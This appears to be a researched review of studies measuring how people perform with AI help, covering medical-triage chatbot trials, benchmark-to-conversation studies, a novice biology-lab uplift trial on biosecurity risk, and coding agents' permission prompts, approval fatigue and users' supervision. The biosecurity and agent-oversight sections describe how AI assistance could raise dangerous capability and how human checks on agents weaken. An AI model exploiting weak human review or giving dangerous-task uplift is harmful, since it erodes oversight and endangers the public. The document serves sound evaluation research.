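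None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often people chose the correct level of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the confidence interval for a difference between two groups is about ±5.6 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

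Choosing the right level of care is arguably more important than identifying the condition, since a patient with a brain haemorrhage can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. In their plain-language summary of the study, the same team wrote that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", but the data show no clear difference in choosing the level of care.

The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably overstates how much accuracy people lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to be correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a language model asked for every relevant condition will usually name several.

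The gap in choosing a level of care is smaller partly because the models themselves averaged only 56.3%. Participants achieved 43.0%, so following the models' advice perfectly would have gained them only about 13 points. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of other such studies, found similarly modest average accuracies of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople.

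Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been no more accurate at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

### Where the answers were lost

Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition that it would probably have named if given the full scenario. At least another 34 points were lost because the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person's final answer didn't include one.

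The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

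The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

In the most alarming example, two people described the student's terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue to a haemorrhage, although Bean and colleagues present the replies as an extreme case of inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person when the headache started. The first reply was still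 dangerous, because the symptoms that person did report also fit meningitis.

The second loss occurred after the model had made a good suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking a suggestion at random would have worked nearly as well, so people were apparently poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

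Some people judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back some symptoms and used them to check the model's suggestions. A user of Llama 3 steered the conversation back to the right answer after the model had misread the symptoms. These examples come from only 30 conversations, so they show what can go wrong or right but not how often.

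Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed people about using symptom apps and language models. They found that people tend to let the technology gather and analyse information, but combine that information and make the final decision themselves. If that is typical, more accurate diagnosis won't be enough unless the model also helps people recognise which suggestions to act on.

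### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested two ways to predict these problems without recruiting participants. The first used MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of people who had used that model in the matching scenario.

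The models' exam scores were higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and at choosing a level of care in 26 of them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

This is good evidence that a model can pass a medical exam and still be little help to patients, but weaker evidence that exam scores have no predictive value. There were only ten scenarios, and some had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the haemorrhage), so chance could have hidden a moderate correlation.

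The second method replaced the participants with simulated users. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They did much better than the real participants on both questions.

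The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas real people varied. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its input and can restate the symptoms accurately every time, but a real person may get bored or forget to mention a detail, such as that the pain comes after meals.

A simulation that overestimates everyone's accuracy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hardest. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated patients' accuracy in each scenario to that of real people. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in simulated patients' accuracy matched a 10-point difference in real people's. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between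 −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no indication of which scenarios were hard. Each slope is imprecise because it comes from just ten scenarios, but all six confidence intervals exclude 1.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Exam questions and patient scenarios are different tasks, which makes their results harder to compare. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by giving the same questions to models and to people. It used 396 questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The selected questions covered conceptual physics, moral judgement and mathematics at three levels.

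Their main study had 650 participants in the US, who earned $5 plus ten cents for each right answer. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some had to attempt each of the nine before using the chatbot, while others could use it straight away. The researchers disabled copying, so people had to type the questions themselves, and they usually put them in their own words.

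How the researchers tested the models alone made a large difference. Many benchmark tests require a model to answer with a single letter. Measured that way, the models' scores differed from those of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, as they do in a chat, the average difference fell to 10 points. GPT-4o's score on high school mathematics rose from about 50% to 85% with this change alone. These are the results with free answers:

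| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92%, 90% | 81% | 88% | 86%, 90% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70%, 73% | 45% | 64% | 62%, 64% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52%, 52% | 40% | 41% | 46%, 48% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84%, 84% | 46% | 62% | 67%, 73% |
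| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79%, 78% | 79% | 49% | 72%, 74% |

(Where there are two figures, the first is for people who could use the chatbot straight away and the second for those who tried the question first. The two columns for people alone come from the participants assigned to each model.)

GPT-4o made people much more accurate in mathematics and physics, but they still scored well below GPT-4o alone, so there was augmentation without synergy. People using Llama did about as well in mathematics as Llama alone. In moral scenarios, they did far better than Llama alone but no better than people without it. People using a chatbot did not significantly outperform the better of the two alone in any subject.

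The choice of model also made less difference to users' results than to benchmark scores. GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by an average of 25 points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points. A company that relies on benchmark scores to choose between an expensive model and a small one that runs on a phone could easily overestimate how much the expensive one would help its customers.

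Benchmark accuracy also did not reliably predict which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with a chatbot had performed like the chatbot alone.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, in which someone enters a near-exact version of the question and the model's answer becomes the final one. The researchers also looked at questions that a model working alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 but that a person using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. People had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number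 needed for the calculation. These figures are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the conversations.

Most of these errors happened before the person saw a right answer, while in the medical experiment more happened afterwards. The type of question may explain the difference. People can match a mathematical answer to one of four options and may be able to follow the working, but they can't check a list of possible illnesses in either way.

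People sometimes got a correct answer from a model that almost never gave one on its own. In conversations where the person answered correctly but the model's accuracy alone was below 10%, the model had given the right answer nearly half the time. The person's wording or a follow-up question had apparently helped.

Chatbots helped more in Chang and colleagues' experiment than in the medical one. Among people who tried a question first, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the chatbot, while 10% of right answers became wrong. But Chang and colleagues told people not to use any other tools, whereas Bean and colleagues' control group could search the internet. A chatbot can therefore be much better than no tool at all without being better than a search engine.

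The ban on copying limits what the experiment shows about students who paste their homework into a chatbot. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind but no text to copy. They point out that the free-answer test of the model alone is already a good estimate of what happens when people paste, so the benchmark may be a reasonable guide for those users.

### Training a simulated user on real conversations

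Simulated users might be more realistic if they learned from real ones. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using the conversations about 237 of the questions. The simulator learned to write a person's first message, continue the conversation and choose a final answer, including wrong answers that real people had chosen. The researchers then tested it on the remaining questions, against four other ways of predicting how people would do:

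| Method of prediction | With GPT-4o: correlation, average error | With Llama: correlation, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single letter | 0.30, 31 points | 0.21, 40 points |
| Model alone, free answer | 0.49, 20 points | 0.61, 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL, an earlier simulator | 0.50, 18 points | 0.43, 22 points |
| New simulator before training | 0.41, 19 points | 0.39, 23 points |
| New simulator after training | 0.63, 15 points | 0.65, 17 points |

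Before training, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make and, like the simulated patients, greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training raised the correlation by 0.22 to 0.26, the improvement that Chang and colleagues emphasise.

The trained simulator had a smaller advantage over the free-answer benchmark, which uses no simulated user or human data. For Llama, the simulator's correlation was only 0.04 higher and its average error 3 points smaller. The advantage was clearer for GPT-4o, with a correlation 0.14 higher and an average error 5 points smaller. Without training, the simulator did worse than the free-answer benchmark for Llama and at best about equally well for GPT-4o.

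Even the trained simulator was off by 15 to 17 points on a typical question. Some of that error is unavoidable, because each question had only a handful of human answers to compare with. A more serious limitation is that the simulator was tested on questions from the same five subjects, and conversations with the same two chatbots, as in its training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the simulator could predict how people will do with a new model or in a new field, which is what a developer would want it to do.

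### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

The models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether that will help users or only widen the gap between the models' scores and users' results.

Some tests of newer systems still don't include users. According to Advisory Board (2026), researchers gave 60 medical scenarios, in 16 variations each, to ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI announced in January 2026. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the service gave less urgent advice when the description played down the symptoms. In one asthma scenario, its reply identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. This is useful to test because worried patients often play down their symptoms, but the researchers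 wrote the messages themselves.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors and sometimes recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. The study shows that a newer model still makes some of the same mistakes, but it was also a benchmark, so it didn't measure how often users would act on them.

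Webster, Virmani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for more details before it answers. This addresses one of the main problems in Bean and colleagues' transcripts, where people left out symptoms because they didn't know they were important. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated this chatbot more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary one. In interviews and other studies, people valued being asked questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

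*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a much larger test, followed in October 2026. Researchers offered 5,960 users of the Google Health app either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of a structured assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the structured assistants' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's situation than the basic chatbot's, and about as safe. Users of the structured assistants more often reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask.

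These results are promising, but they don't show that the gap has narrowed. Both studies compared one chatbot with another and relied on ratings, but GPT-4o's users in the British experiment thought well of it even though it hadn't improved their decisions. A direct test would repeat that experiment with a newer model that asks questions, again comparing users' answers with the model's own and with those of people using a search engine.

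### The case for testing with people, and its cost

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to report a new model's standalone scores together with how well people work with it. Besides accuracy, they would measure how much people learn, how hard they have to think, whether they rely on the AI when they should, and how well the person and the AI recover from misunderstandings. Existing benchmarks mostly reward confident answers, so a model gets little credit for asking a good question. Bean and colleagues' transcripts support this complaint, since the advice might have changed if the model had asked when the headache began.

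Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real software problems and comparing a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. They also note that tests of whether someone could misuse an AI, for instance to design a biological weapon, already in effect test a person and an AI together.

Payments to participants in these experiments were modest, at about £3,000 for Bean and colleagues and no more than about $4,100 for Chang and colleagues' main study. These sums exclude recruitment fees and the time of seven doctors and many researchers, which probably cost far more. But scenarios and software can be reused for the next model, which is why Kulveit and colleagues propose shared testing platforms.

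They also cite LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, as evidence that crowdsourcing can work. It is an awkward precedent because votes record which answer people prefer, and Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that this isn't necessarily the correct one. A shared platform would need tasks with known answers.

Slowness is a more serious problem, though testing with participants causes only some of the delay. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks in autumn 2024, but their article appeared almost 16 months later, by which time people were using newer models. A developer testing its own product before release wouldn't have to wait for journal publication, but it might still have to delay the release by several weeks, and repeating the test for every minor update would be impractical. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore keep such tests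 for systems close to release.

The third objection is that the results are hard to reproduce because people vary so much. Kulveit and colleagues answer that other sciences deal with this through larger samples, standard procedures and comparisons within the same person. They also want researchers to measure how skilled participants are at using AI, because a more experienced group could make a model look better than it is.

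These methods help, but they don't make tests with people as precise as benchmarks. In a pilot study with 100 participants, Chang and colleagues detected no significant difference between people using GPT-4o and people using the smaller GPT-4o mini, and dropped the smaller model from the main study. The two models may have been about equally useful, or the pilot may have been too small to detect a difference. Tests with people are therefore a poor way to rank models of similar quality, but a much better way to find out whether any of them improves on what people already do.

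## Novices in a biology laboratory: testing a predicted risk with people

AI models now outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, and many biosecurity specialists worry that the models could help an untrained person do dangerous work. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested part of this possibility with 153 novices in a laboratory. Those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. In another 2026 study, novices who answered biology questions on a computer did much better with AI than without it.

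### From a test score to a risk

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, Luca Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safety measures that year. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

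A low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. A model that fails questions experts can answer is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work those questions describe, so companies could use low scores to help rule out a risk. A high score shows only that the model can give good advice. The novice still has to ask for that advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand. Bean and colleagues found that people seeking medical advice did far worse than the chatbots they consulted.

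Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Measuring it requires a control group, since a determined novice can already learn a lot from textbooks and videos. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use the term for any increase in capability that comes from access to AI, and whether the increase is good or bad depends on who benefits and for what purpose.

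### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the Boston area for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, all with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, so the participants were not necessarily new to biology.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

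Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them. This matters because the trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though the funders had no authority over the design.

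These were the success rates. The figures for separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
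| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences for the core sequence or its separate tasks was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (*p* = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant: 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, against 62.5% of those without (*p* = 0.025).

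That last result is weaker than it looks. Leaving out people who stopped attending can undo the balance that randomisation creates. Hong and colleagues also didn't adjust for testing several tasks, and they used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double the *p* values.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, more people with AI than without it had completed the step. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Using a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

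### Why the result fits both no effect and a sizeable one

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If one more person with AI and one fewer without it had succeeded, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, at 6.5% compared with 5.3%.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

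Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting many more successes than occurred, assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the sequence. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% and 27%. At the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

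The trial counts against the effect the forecasters expected. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, which excludes a gain of 15 points. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result. A smaller gain could still matter, because if many people attempted something dangerous, doubling a low success rate would double the number who succeeded.

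Hong and colleagues later pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad range of plausible effects and uses the data to narrow it. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related but not identical, so results from a task that many people completed, such as cell culture, could inform the estimates for tasks that few completed.

For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) For a task that 12% of people complete without AI, the interval covers these possibilities:

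| Ratio | Success rate with AI |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit) | 9% |
| 1 (no effect) | 12% |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 17% |
| 2.62 (upper limit) | 31% |

In the model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%, which leaves about a one in seven chance that it made no difference or did harm. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular modelling choice.

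### Larger gains on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks that could be done entirely on a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

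AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which the paper's abstract wrongly describes as 4.16 times more accurate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of questions on which o3 had beaten most experts, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. Experts without AI averaged 22.2%. But novices often failed to use the models' full capabilities. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices using AI scored 25.3%.

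AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so novices didn't need AI to find information. That is plausible, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, and some of the models refused to answer.

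The kind of task matters because a person can submit an AI's answer to a written question as their own, but in a laboratory the answer is only a plan, and several stages of physical work must then succeed. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of making a workable plan from 20% to 70%, but only one novice in ten can carry out a workable plan. Overall success rises from 2% to 7%. A written test of the plan would clearly show AI's effect. A laboratory trial with 75 people in each group would produce, on average, one or two successes without AI and about five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

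*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The results give this some support. If accuracy without AI was 5%, the interval from Zhang and colleagues means that accuracy with AI was about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, which barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62.

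But the studies also differed in who took part. Some of the people in the computer study had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, so they may have been better at using AI than the laboratory novices. A cleaner comparison would have the same people write a plan and then carry it out, and score the plan and the lab work separately.

### Bad advice and unpractised users

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that text can't teach manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

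However, the advice was often wrong. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks that supports this. The researchers looked at one task's planning step, which required only work on a computer.

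The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as getting it right, but many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

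Lack of manual skill may therefore have been a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. The 41% could be too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. These counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people without AI made the same mistakes less often.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and handle poorly written prompts better, so a new trial might find more uplift. This is reasonable, but it again uses the quality of a model's answers to predict what novices will achieve.

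Novices might also do better if they were more skilled at using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the model had no images to use in diagnosing their failed experiments. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture. But the estimate was very imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, so practice might still be useful.

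### Slow trials and fast releases

Four new leading models came out during the eight-week trial. The AI group received two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the results don't measure any one model. All the models were at least six months old by the time Hong and colleagues published.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for developing two well-known biology benchmarks. He sees staffing as the greater obstacle, because four people worked on the trial for over a year.

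Righetti proposes testing every model on benchmarks and running a trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. He points out that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it. A company that lets anyone download a model can't take it back if a later trial shows that it's dangerous.

Better benchmarks might reduce the need for trials. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The new test may better show whether a model understands a failed experiment, but it still doesn't involve novices.

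A trial of novices is also an imperfect guide to a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could study between sessions, which the participants weren't allowed to do. The trial also didn't test whether AI would help trained scientists do something new and dangerous. Righetti expects that to be much harder to test, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define than success in an established procedure.

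## Coding agents: when developers approve, interrupt and misjudge the gain

In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. Many programmers have since moved to supervising agents that carry out many steps on their own. Data from Anthropic's own coding agent show that users individually approve fewer steps as they gain experience. The data don't show whether users notice when something goes wrong. When Anthropic tested how well people review single steps, most participants approved a dangerous one.

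### Permission, questions and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A chatbot can suggest a change to a program, but a coding agent can open the files, make the change and run the tests. One request may lead to dozens of steps, and the developer has to choose how closely to follow them.

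A person can regain control from a coding agent when it asks permission for a step, when it asks a question, or when the person interrupts it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

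Designers can reduce approval requests by having the agent ask only before steps that are hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers labelled each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button might complete a purchase, so a second language model first judges whether the agent needs permission.

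Choosing when to ask for help is a kind of deferral, but methods that learn a deferral rule from past cases need a record of which decisions were right. Mozannar and colleagues point out that no such record exists for when to interrupt a user, so they instructed their agent to try everything else before asking for help.

### Slower work that felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run for METR. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large, well-known open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

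The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's early-2025 models. They recorded their working time and usually their screens.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
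|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the developers were wrong to think that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

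The developers were reasonably good at judging tasks in general, and their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged only how AI affected the time taken. This is hard to learn from experience because a developer does each task once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the work feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

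The slowdown may not apply to most programming. These developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues think AI could well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is likely to outlast the slowdown itself, because better tools don't show a developer how long a task would have taken without them.

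### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results that pointed towards a speed-up:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
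| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much.

The main problem was that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join an experiment that banned it for half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was banned. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the ban.

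METR concludes that its figures probably understate the speed-up, since the missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected AI to help most. Those expectations may be unreliable, because developers' expectations in the first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Even so, the figures would be too low if AI helps more with the tasks people hold back than with the ones they submit, which seems likely.

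*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, explored how much the selection could have reduced the measured speed-up. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a 20% speed-up, which its author says is not a best guess.

Measuring time also became harder, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else until it finishes can't easily say how long the first task took. METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but might drive away even more of those who depend on AI.

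Surveys avoid these problems, but they rely on people's own estimates of the gain, which the first trial showed can be wrong. When METR (2026) asked people in a May survey how much faster AI had made their work, the median answer was three times as fast. That would cut task time by 67%, far more than either experiment measured, although the tools had improved by then. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group in the survey, and METR suggests that they had its earlier findings in mind.

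### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

How closely users supervise an agent can also reflect their judgment of it. In Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

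Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, commented that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. They still let around 91% of turns run uninterrupted. This may be reasonable, since the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds and many turns probably need no intervention.

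Experienced users might interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention than beginners, because someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt to stop a bad step, while someone who approves each step can refuse it. The reasons for interrupting also give limited support to the idea that users are watching for mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the person had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

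The comparison by experience may also be skewed because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group even if nobody's habits changed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the approval setting is the default for new users, so some of the change may come from the product's design.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

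All of these figures come from Anthropic's study of its own product, and Claude classified the complexity of the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Anthropic also uses the results to argue that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, a rule that would make its product less convenient. The sessions are private, so outsiders can't check them. These limitations don't make the counts wrong, but the claim that users are actively monitoring the agent is Anthropic's interpretation of them.

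### How well people check a single step

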